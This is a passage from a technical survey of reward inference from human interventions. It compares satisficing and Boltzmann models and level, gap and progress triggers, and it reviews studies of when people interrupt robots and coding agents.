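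A wrong β is harmless in this analysis because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, behaviour in the model depends only on β multiplied by the reward. A learner that assumes half the true β therefore infers rewards twice as large, in the same order. This is consistent with the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that guessing β too high can do serious damage, because they studied learners with limited data, for which one accidental press can heavily influence what they infer.

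Two later papers examine whether a small error in the model of the person leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that the error in the reward can be large. In tasks with continuous actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner assumes but have a true reward function very far from the one the learner infers. The proof constructs such a person by making them unusually fond of the actions that appear in the data. In the paper's example, the person is a billion times more likely to take actions in a tiny interval around the observed one than the Boltzmann formula would suggest. Hong and colleagues consider such a person very unlikely in practice.

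They then prove a more hopeful result. If behaviour satisfies strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the error in the human model. Roughly, this condition means that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better.

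Their experiments support the hopeful result, since in all of them a more accurate model of the person went with a more accurate estimate of the reward. In grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about nearby rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some simulated players misjudged the engine's power and others were still learning to play. Hong and colleagues also collected landing attempts from ten real people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

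However, the hopeful result doesn't cover a strict satisficer. Once the robot's work is above her threshold, the probability that she stays silent is 1, however much better the work becomes. Strong log-concavity requires the logarithm of this probability to keep curving, so a flat stretch violates it. Hong and colleagues also assume that unlimited data would single out one best-fitting reward function, but every value from 4 to 10 fits the owner's silence equally well. None of the biases they tested was a threshold.

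Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticize both assumptions and the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Two reward functions can have nearly the same parameters yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that runs from 0, when two reward functions rank every policy identically, to 1. By this measure, a small error in behaviour does not guarantee a small error in the reward under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann model. Part of the reason is that someone nearly indifferent between two options might choose the first 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and these almost identical behaviours imply opposite preferences.

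Skalse and Abate find the same fragility when the learner slightly misjudges how much the person discounts later rewards. A reward function can contain large bonuses followed by large penalties that cancel exactly at one discount rate. At a slightly different rate, they leave a remainder that can outweigh all the other rewards.

These theorems concern guarantees over all possible reward functions, including very contrived ones, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling some of them out could weaken the results. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the location of the landing pad, which leaves little room for hidden bonuses and penalties. Real tasks probably lie somewhere in between. For a satisficing overseer, though, the worry doesn't depend on contrived cases, because her departure from the Boltzmann model is large and occurs at every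 level of quality above her threshold.

The exact shape of the noise can matter. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who infers values from the choices of an agent that is still learning which option gives the highest reward. If the observer starts with wrong beliefs about one option, the error is largest early on and generally shrinks with more observations. Using the wrong curve to convert choice probabilities back into values also produces an error, even though both curves in the study are smooth. A sharp threshold differs from either curve far more than the two curves differ from each other.

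### Irrational behaviour as evidence

A robot could learn from a person's departures from rationality if it modelled them correctly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and compared what a learner could infer from each. All but one of the biases, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, provided the learner modelled the bias correctly.

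In one of the tasks, a driver had to merge between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward function. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The three-step drivers' behaviour supplied about half the information needed to tell which of four reward functions they had, compared with almost none for the seven-step drivers.

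Using the wrong model also led to large errors. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased people with the Boltzmann model, the learner's beliefs were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid world walked to a small reward because a larger one was too far away to notice. The learner inferred that the small reward was nearly as valuable as the large one.

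Cundy and Filan describe a related failure. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A learner that assumes the person considered every option could conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis. In a simulated taxi world, standard inference failed on drivers who relied on familiar routes, while a learner that allowed for such habits remained accurate. Cundy and Filan kept the Boltzmann noise and changed only the set of options it applied to.

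Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength still did better in many cases than one that assumed Boltzmann behaviour. This suggests that a robot could benefit from knowing that its owner is a satisficer even if it has her threshold slightly wrong. But Chan and colleagues didn't simulate satisficers, and their results may not fully carry over. Irrationality helped in their experiments because the biased people's behaviour varied more with what they wanted, which is only partly true of satisficers. A satisficer's choices show that 5 is acceptable, which an optimizer who always takes 10 would never reveal, but they don't vary with how much better 10 is.

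*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes keeping the Boltzmann formula but varying β between comparisons, so that judgements that probably reflect a bias count for less. In principle, this could accommodate a satisficer if the learner set β to 0 when both options are acceptable and to a high value when only one is. To do this, the learner would first have to know the overseer's threshold.

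### Why behaviour alone cannot choose the model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the robot needs further assumptions to work out from the data whether its owner is a satisficer. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The owner who steps in below 4 could therefore be a satisficer who wants clean floors, or she could love dirty floors and reliably act against that preference.

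Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation is about as simple as the first, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. For instance, the person may want nothing at all and just happen to act this way, or may want to do exactly what they do at each moment. The sensible explanation has to include all the person's biases, which takes much more information.

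Armstrong and Mindermann already assume perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour, so more observations wouldn't help the learner. It needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Satisficing can still be tested despite their result. Caplin and colleagues could test for it because they paid participants in money and so knew what each option was worth.

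*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an observer's assumptions about a person's mistakes can add to what it learns about their preferences. The observer watches somebody who is still discovering what they like, such as a viewer trying out film genres. If it assumes only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks towards zero, it can learn which genre is best but not how good the others are. If it assumes that the viewer's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern with a known β, it can recover the value of every genre, once it fixes the total of those values. It learns more in the second case because it assumes that larger mistakes are rarer. A viewer who settles for a genre worth 5 when another is worth 10 fits neither assumption, because they continue to lose 5 with every film.

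*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the human model from examples instead of fixing a formula in advance, and it can in principle handle very general kinds of behaviour. It requires a dataset of demonstrations from people who behave like those the system will later meet. For a robot's owner, the equivalent would be records of interventions in which somebody had measured the quality of the robot's work independently of whether the owner stepped in.

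## Models of what triggers an intervention

To learn from its owner's interventions, the cleaning robot needs a formula for how likely she is to step in. Most published models fit one general form:

P(intervene) = F((threshold − m) / σ)

Here m is whatever the overseer monitors, such as the quality of the cleaning, and σ measures how noisy her decisions are. The function F rises as m falls further below the threshold, usually along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

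Suppose m equals q, the worth of the work, the threshold is 4, and F is the cumulative normal distribution, Φ. With σ at 1, the owner steps in 98% of the time when the work is worth 2, 16% of the time when it is worth 5, and almost never when it is worth 9. With σ at 3, these figures become 75%, 37% and 5%. As σ shrinks towards zero, her behaviour approaches that of the strict satisficer in the first example.

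If F is instead a logistic curve and σ is 1, the formula gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann stop button with a rationality coefficient of 1. The owner may be monitoring q and comparing it with a fixed standard of 4, or she may be monitoring the difference between q and the value of stopping the robot, which happens to be 4. Both readings predict the same behavior until the value of stopping changes. If it rose to 6, only an owner who monitors the difference would press the button more often.

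The first owner has a level trigger, intervening when the quality of the robot's behaviour is too low, regardless of the alternatives. The second has a gap trigger, intervening when the behaviour is too far below the best available alternative. For her, that alternative is stopping the robot, but in other models it is doing the job herself.

### Level triggers

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes an early level trigger, used in teaching a car to weave between parked vehicles. The paper assumes that the human expert has a "permitted set" of states that seem safe. The expert takes over when the car leaves this set, steers it back, and then returns control. In the general formula, m takes only two values, safe and unsafe, and there is no noise.

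Kelly and colleagues' set contains only states, so it can't distinguish a car about to brake from one about to accelerate in the same position. Spencer and colleagues' "good enough" set can make this distinction because it contains pairs of states and actions. They give each pair a cost Q, and a pair is good enough if Q is at most a bound B. In the general formula, m is −Q and the threshold is −B. A pair can be good enough even if another action in the same state would have a lower cost.

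Spencer and colleagues also built a simulated expert with its own cost function and bound. It took over whenever the cost of the learner's action exceeded the bound and kept control until the cost fell below it again. Learning went best at an intermediate bound, because a strict expert took over so often that the learner made few mistakes to learn from, while a lenient one hardly corrected it. In a separate driving game, the expert's scores came from a neural network that often rated similar-looking situations very differently. Learners trained on its interventions stopped improving early, which suggests that noise in what the overseer monitors can matter as much as the bound.

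Overseers may also react to small errors that accumulate. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models an expert who adds up the robot's errors over a recent window and intervenes when the total exceeds a threshold α. Suppose the window is 30 steps long and the robot makes an error of 1 at every step. An expert with an α of 5 takes over at the sixth step, and one with an α of 20 at the twenty-first. If each error is only 0.5, the total levels off at about 15 and the second expert never intervenes. A single large error can make either expert intervene immediately.

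Zhu and colleagues use a high threshold α for an expert who is distracted or has come to trust the robot to recover from its mistakes. This helps predict delays but makes preferences harder to learn, because a distracted expert hasn't become more willing to accept bad driving. The researchers therefore ask experts afterwards what threshold they were using. If an expert intervened with an α of 8 but didn't intervene with an α of 5, the first stretch of driving must have been worse than the second. If the thresholds were reversed, we couldn't tell which was worse.

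In practice, their method is not a pure level trigger, because the learned cost partly measures how far the robot's action is from an alternative, the action the expert would have taken. This happens because, to keep the cost realistic, they add random changes to the expert's actions and train the cost to equal the size of the change.

### Gap triggers

In the simplest model that compares a machine's action with an alternative, a teacher intervenes whenever the machine acts differently than the teacher would. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a learner driving behind a slow car tries to overtake it, while a cautious teacher would stay behind. Under this rule, the teacher will block every attempt to overtake, even when overtaking is better.

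Xue and colleagues instead have the teacher, a trained program, estimate the total reward that would follow from the learner's action and from its own. The teacher intervenes only if its own action is better by more than a margin ε. They prove that the total reward under this shared control can't fall far below what the teacher would get alone. If rewards count 1% less with each step and ε is 0.1, the shortfall is at most 10. Unlike the rule that compares actions, this one sets no upper limit tied to the teacher's performance, so a good learner can outperform its teacher.

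Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use a similar rule to simulate human experts. RLIF stands for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback. The expert intervenes with probability β if

Q(s, expert's action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Q is a value here, so higher is better, and β is a probability rather than the rationality coefficient. Luo and colleagues suggest setting β to about 0.95. The simulated expert then misses one in twenty of the gaps larger than δ, and steps in one time in twenty when there is no such gap. In terms of the general formula, m is the robot's value minus the expert's, the threshold is −δ, and F jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 instead of rising smoothly.

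The Q in this rule need not describe the expert's skill. A person may recognize that a robot is holding a peg badly without being able to insert the peg themselves, so Luo and colleagues give the expert one policy for acting and a separate value function for judging. They tested this in a simulated walking task with an expert that walked badly. On a scale where a strong reference policy scores 100, the trained robot scored about 103 when the expert judged with a good value function and 34 when it judged with a poor one.

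In their experiments, Luo and colleagues used a relative margin, so the expert tended to intervene when the robot's action was worth less than 97% of the expert's own. An owner who could clean to a standard of 9 would tend to step in below about 8.7. The relative margin works only when values are positive. If both actions were worth −10, the threshold would be −9.7, and the expert would tend to step in even though its own action was no better.

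### The effort of intervening

None of these gap triggers explains why an overseer would allow a margin. One possible reason is that intervening takes effort. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) studied people who push a robot arm to correct it, for example when it carries a mug of coffee too far above the table. They assume that the person wants the task done well but also wants to limit their effort, which is modeled as a penalty proportional to the square of the force they apply.

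A quadratic penalty predicts that people will rarely do nothing. Suppose a push of force u improves the task by g × u and incurs a penalty of λ × u². The best push is then g/(2λ), which is small when there is little to gain but never zero. A person who followed this model would correct every flaw they noticed, though they would correct minor ones only slightly. To explain why people often do nothing, a model needs a fixed penalty for any intervention, however small.

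Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, includes a fixed cost of this kind and also models the overseer's beliefs about what the robot will do. In their example, a household robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The user is likely to step in because they expect the robot to knock the jar over, but less likely if the jar is plastic, because less is at stake. The user has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, since a robot can't stop to announce every movement.

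The model has three steps:

1. The user thinks of an action a that they would take themselves. They choose it by the Boltzmann formula with a rationality coefficient of 1.
2. They predict what the robot will do, using a "mental model" that gives each possible robot action a probability.
3. They intervene with probability Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c), where E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the robot's action a′ under the mental model and c is the cost of intervening.

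Averaging over the actions the user might think of gives the overall chance of an intervention. The model is called a probit model, after the statistical method that uses Φ to predict yes-or-no choices. For the owner who can clean to a standard of 9 and has a c of 5, it gives the same figures as the level trigger with a threshold of 4.

The robot doesn't know the values Q in the formula, so Korkmaz and Bıyık eliminate them using a property of the Boltzmann formula. When the coefficient is 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities. For example, if the user is about 7.4 times as likely to choose one action as another, the first is worth 2 more. The probability of intervening therefore depends only on the user's own policy, the mental model and c.

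MILE trains one neural network for each of the two unknowns. The network for the user's policy is also the policy that the robot will eventually follow. For tasks with continuous actions, the training loss is

J = λ × J₁ + (1 − λ) × J₂

where λ is 0.5 in the experiments and has nothing to do with Losey and colleagues' penalty. J₁ measures how badly the model predicts whether the user intervened at each moment, including the silent ones, and it adjusts both networks. J₂ measures how badly the policy predicts what the user did during interventions, and it adjusts only the policy. When the user stays silent, J₁ moves the networks towards a state in which the expected robot actions look nearly as good as the user's own.

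#### How well MILE works

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on a spacecraft-landing game and three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one round of training, with the same number of interventions for each method, MILE did best or tied for best on all four. It tied with three imitation methods, including HG-DAgger, on the landing game and with RLIF on the peg task. With repeated training on the drawer and peg tasks, MILE matched the simulated expert's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it.

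However, the simulated people in these tests followed MILE's own intervention model. The results therefore show that the method learns efficiently if its model of people is right, but they provide no evidence that the model is right.

In the next test, a real person supervised a robot arm as it tried to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box. The initial policy couldn't do this. After four rounds with three intervention trajectories each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the competing imitation methods made little progress.

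Finally, Korkmaz and Bıyık tested how well the model predicted the interventions of ten participants supervising the same task. It did better than a neural network trained on each person's earlier rounds, and better than always guessing "no intervention", which would be right about 60 to 70% of the time. But they did not compare it with a level trigger, which might have predicted the interventions just as well. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, also object that MILE's success at improving the robot doesn't establish that its model accurately reflects how people decide. In their data, several features of the robot's motion together predicted corrections better than a single Boltzmann measure of optimality.

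We should also be careful about interpreting c as effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık chose c and σ separately for each task, partly because log-probabilities vary in scale from task to task, and in simulation they tuned c to keep the intervention rate below 30%. With the real robot, c was 70 and σ was 100, so by the formula a user who saw no difference between their own action and the robot's would still intervene 24% of the time. In the landing game, where c was 3 and σ was 1, the figure is about 0.1%, a difference that can hardly reflect how tiring it is to take the controls.

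Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two other limits. The model uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover, and it assumes the user predicts the robot accurately. Teegavarapu and colleagues address the first limit with a progress trigger, in which m is how much the robot has improved its situation over a recent period.

### Why a gap trigger is not satisficing

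Korkmaz and Bıyık's "good enough" reading of silence sounds like satisficing. But without the noise, their user is choosing between two options. Leaving the robot alone is worth Q(robot), and stepping in is worth Q(own) − c. The user steps in exactly when

Q(own) − c > Q(robot)

which is the same as saying that the gap exceeds c. This person always picks the better option once effort is included, and adding noise turns them into a noisy optimizer. The margin δ in RLIF has the same interpretation if it represents the trouble of taking over. The Boltzmann stop button, too, is a gap trigger, with stopping as the alternative and no extra cost.

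Simon's satisficer, by contrast, doesn't have to know what else is possible. A passenger who has never driven can decide that a taxi ride is too rough but can't work out how much better their own driving would be, so only the level trigger describes them.

The owner is satisficing if she now applies her standard without reconsidering it, even though, as with optimal stopping, she may have first arrived at 4 by weighing how well she could clean against the effort. The important question for the robot is whether her threshold changes when doing the cleaning herself becomes a better or worse alternative.

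### A test that separates them

We can tell which trigger an overseer has by holding the robot's performance fixed and improving the best alternative. Interventions will rise if she has a gap trigger and stay the same if she has a level trigger. The table shows the predicted chance of an intervention for an overseer with a threshold of 4 and one with a c of 5, with σ = 1 for both.

| Worth of the robot's work | Worth of the owner's own work | Level trigger | Gap trigger |
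|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 9 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 10 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 7 | 84% | 16% |

Every row except the second separates the two owners. The last row reverses the test by lowering the robot's work and the alternative equally, so the gap stays at 4. This might happen on a day when muddy shoes make the floor hard for anybody to clean. The owner with a level trigger now steps in most of the time, although she can improve the floor no more than before.

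A better mop might confound the test by making cleaning easier as well as more thorough, which would lower c as quality rises. The owner also has to know that her alternative has improved. Aspiration levels can move too, as they do in Cyert and March's firms when rivals do well, so a satisficer who sees what the new mop can do may gradually become less tolerant of the robot. An immediate jump in interventions would therefore be better evidence for a gap trigger than a slow rise over several weeks.

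Making it easier to intervene, for example with a remote control, is a less useful test. A gap trigger predicts more interventions, but a satisficer would also intervene more if she had hoped for 7 and accepted 4 only because she didn't want to leave the sofa.

Research on how people use automation offers some indirect evidence. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models how an operator's preference between automatic and manual control changes over a series of decisions, so the operator's own ability is part of the comparison. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes a small body of research suggesting that when people can turn automation on and off, their decisions depend on a combination of trust in the automation and confidence in themselves. Self-confidence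 is a belief about the alternative to automation, so this favours a gap trigger.

The same research suggests that the automation's accuracy doesn't affect whether people decide to use it. This fits neither trigger well, since both predict more interventions when the machine does worse. People may be responding to a mistaken impression of the machine's accuracy. Deciding whether to use a machine is also different from interrupting one that is already working.

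### What silence means in each model

The models differ in what a robot can conclude from being left alone.

| Model | What silence implies, apart from noise |
|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | The current state is safe |
| Spencer and colleagues | The action is good enough in this state |
| Zhu and colleagues | Recent errors add up to no more than α |
| Xue and colleagues | The teacher could not do better by more than ε |
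| Luo and colleagues | The expert's action is not better by more than δ |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | The user doesn't expect to do better by more than c |

In MILE, a user's choice not to intervene is evidence of what she expected the robot to do, and only indirectly of what it did. If a software update has made the cleaning robot worse but its owner still expects work worth 6, she will leave it alone while it does work worth 2, and the robot would be wrong to take this as approval.

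Silence can be much more informative under a gap trigger than under a level trigger. If the owner could clean to a standard of 9 and steps in whenever she could do better by more than 0.5, her silence means the robot's work is worth at least 8.5. A robot that assumes this about an owner with a level trigger of 4 will badly overestimate its work. The error can also grow when the robot hasn't changed. Suppose the robot assumes a gap trigger with a c of 5, and the owner buys the better mop, which raises her own standard from 9 to 10. If she stays silent, the robot will raise its estimate of its work from at least 4 to at least 5, although she has never compared its work with hers.

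It is often more cautious to assume a level trigger, but doing so can also mislead the robot. On the muddy day, an owner with a gap trigger might be able to clean only to a standard of 6, so she might leave the robot alone even when its work is worth 2. A robot that believes she has a fixed threshold of 4 would wrongly conclude that its work is worth at least 4.

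## When people intervene and how their tolerance changes

Most tests of trigger models have used simulated people. The scarcer records of real people suggest that overseers respond to a stretch of behaviour rather than a single action, and that their tolerance depends partly on what they have come to expect from the machine.

### Stalled progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. Each person supervised each task once, giving 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. Participants watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a hand controller.

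The researchers trained a reference program to do the tasks well and used its value estimates to score each moment. The robot earned a reward only for success, and later success counted for less, so the value of a state, V\*(s), indicates how close the robot is to finishing.

The researchers first compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best action in the same state, which is what many gap triggers depend on. The ratio was nearly the same whether or not people took over. Recent progress distinguished interventions from non-interventions much better. For every participant and every task, people tended to take over after V\* had levelled off or fallen.

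A likely reason is that a single action matters very little when a robot acts many times a minute. Suppose success is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces that value by 1%. V\* is then about 0.61 when the robot is fifty steps from success. An action that wastes one step keeps 99% of that value, so it hardly looks like a mistake. But after twenty wasted steps V\* is still 0.61, whereas twenty good steps would have raised it to 0.74.

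Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose a progress trigger:

P(intervene at time t) = α if V\*(s at t) − V\*(s at t − k) < δ, and β otherwise

Here k is the number of steps the overseer looks back over, δ is the least progress she accepts, and α and β are probabilities set from the human data. The researchers used one k and one δ for all participants and tasks. An overseer who follows this rule can still be a satisficer, since she accepts any rate of progress above δ. But she judges how fast things are improving, so she may stop a robot that has scrubbed the same clean patch for five minutes and leave alone one that is steadily cleaning a filthy kitchen.

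The researchers tested three models on human data they had held out:

| Model | Predicted interventions that happened | Actual interventions the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress trigger | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress trigger did best, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted didn't happen. People intervened at about 8% of steps, while the model predicted interventions at about 29%. The comparison also left out a level trigger, so we can't tell from it whether people respond more to stalled progress than to a poor state of affairs.

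A second test was whether simulated overseers could replace real ones in comparisons of learning methods. Four people supervised six methods on two of the tasks. The methods' final success rates fell in the same order under simulated overseers with a progress trigger as under the real people, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two models agreed less well with the real ranking. This result is encouraging, but it rests on one ranking from four people, and two of the six methods barely learned under real supervision, so their places in the order mean little.

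The paper's description of the procedure says that participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or "making insufficient progress". If their instructions used similar words, that wording may also have encouraged the pattern the researchers found.

### How good the corrections are

In the same records, people who took over often didn't do much better than the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps needed to finish after a person's action by the number needed after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for actions during takeovers and 1.91 for demonstrations of the whole task. In 83% of takeovers, the robot approached the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference program, and in 30% it ended up further from the goal. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

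These figures probably understate how well people performed. Participants could move the arm and open or close the gripper but couldn't rotate it. The reference program also scores actions by its own way of doing the task, so a person who grasps an object from the left may look inefficient if the program has learned to grasp from the right.

Even so, the figures fit poorly with a gap trigger like Korkmaz and Bıyık's, in which people step in because they expect to do better than the robot. Many of these participants must have either overestimated themselves or stepped in because they would tolerate no more, without comparing the robot's work with their own. In either case, the cleaning robot should treat an intervention as better evidence that its owner was dissatisfied than that she knew what to do instead.

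### The reasons people give

People also intervene outside robotics when an agent gets stuck. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an AI agent that clicks and types in a browser. Participants often stepped in because the agent was repeating an action that didn't work or had chosen the wrong thing on a page. Some stopped it before anything had gone wrong, particularly if a mistake would have been irreversible.

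Others intervened because watching the agent made them notice a preference they hadn't mentioned. Someone who asks for toothpaste may not think to name a brand until the agent is about to buy the wrong one. Such an intervention is hard to describe as a response to quality falling below a threshold, because until then the agent had done what the person asked.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands. The most common reasons they gave for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than requested (51%). Only about a third mentioned a risky command. A developer can object to an overcomplicated approach even when the program works, so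 these overseers seem to care about more than whether the result is acceptable.

Some interruptions aren't complaints. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% of cases users had already received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about what they needed. A robot that treats every stop as a sign of bad work would therefore misread roughly one in five of these interruptions. The percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the interruptions into groups.

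### Differences between people and within one person

There is some evidence on how much overseers differ from one another and on how steady any one of them is.

Guo and colleagues measured how often each participant intervened, when they did so, how much of the work they took over, and whether they handed control back. They sorted participants into four groups. Hands-off users rarely intervened. Collaborative users stepped in early and briefly, then handed control back. Hands-on users intervened often, and takeover users tended to step in late and finish the task themselves. The clustering method produces as many groups as researchers request, so the number four isn't a finding, but participants' habits were consistent across tasks.

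Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave their agents in eleven activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for 2%. The other 70% could include measurement error and individual developers trusting the agent with some activities and not others.

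The same person can also intervene at different times in response to the same machine behaviour. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the second operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over three seconds.

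The study had only two operators, and by the fifth viewing of a video they knew how it ended. All the videos showed failures, so the study measured when people step in more than whether they do. Still, a delay of even a third of a second matters for some learning methods, which treat the step just before an intervention as the mistake. At 30 frames a second, the robot may have taken ten more steps after the one that bothered the operator. Zhang and colleagues respond by having the robot estimate the range of outcomes that might follow an action, including the chance of being stopped, instead of a single average.

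### Drivers who adjust the car

Pressing a pedal to correct a car's speed takes far less effort than getting up to clean a floor, so one would expect a driver's tolerance threshold to lie close to the aspiration level. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* cites earlier road research that fits this expectation. Most takeovers in that research were voluntary adjustments to suit the driver's taste, and drivers who made more of them were less satisfied. Individual drivers also intervened consistently at particular curves but not at similar curves elsewhere, so a single threshold for "speed in curves" would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

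In the study, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5-kilometre country road in a moving simulator. The car controlled its own speed, and drivers could override it with the pedals or change the set speed. They first drove with the standard system and then with one that recorded their interventions and changed its speed at those places on the next drive. Because people tend to react late and too strongly, the adaptive system applied pedal corrections earlier along the road and moved only halfway towards the speed the driver had chosen.

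| Measure | Standard system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with any intervention active | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |

Part of the drop in interventions comes from how the researchers counted them. With the standard system, drivers had to enter the same set-speed change again on each drive, and it counted each time. The adaptive system saved the change, so only new changes counted. The pedal figures are a fairer comparison, and they still fell by almost half. All participants used the standard system first, so practice may also have contributed to the drop.

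Six drivers gave the adaptive system a lower general satisfaction rating than the standard one. Several drivers who preferred the standard system overall still liked the adaptive system's speeds better, but complained that the car didn't explain why it was departing from the set speed, a complaint they couldn't express with a pedal. Drivers were still intervening nearly a quarter of the time when the study ended, and it was too short to tell whether they would eventually have stopped.

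### Experience and fatigue

People change how they oversee a machine as they get used to it. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, Anthropic found that about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

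Experienced users had not necessarily become more or less tolerant. A new user who approves each action can refuse one before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt than someone who approves everything in advance. The two groups may also differ because people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

People may also intervene less because the machine has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so the drop could have happened without any change in the staff's standards.

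Overseers may also fail to intervene because they aren't paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents. So users of the same product scrutinize whole plans much more than a series of individual commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But it is hard to explain such a low refusal rate by the lower stakes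 alone.

Suppose people approve 97% of safe commands. Early in a session they also approve 83% of dangerous ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97/0.83, or about 1.17. After 50 requests they approve 95% of dangerous ones, and the factor falls to 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02. An approval is then almost no evidence that a command is safe, although the testers' views on dangerous commands presumably haven't changed.

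Developers who are careful in one part of the job aren't always careful in another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and heavier use of agents didn't fully explain the difference. These approvals mostly reflect how much attention the developers paid, so a learner would be wrong to treat them as signs of satisfaction.

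### Stricter with a good robot

The best evidence that people judge a robot against what they expect of it comes from *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty participants supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm to correct it. The robot was set to succeed, if left alone, in 75% of 64 trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. The study also varied how clearly the robot's movements revealed where it was going. "Predictable" movements were short and direct, "legible" ones exaggerated the direction of the target, and "illegible" ones headed first towards the wrong place. Each of the six combinations of success rate and movement type had ten participants.

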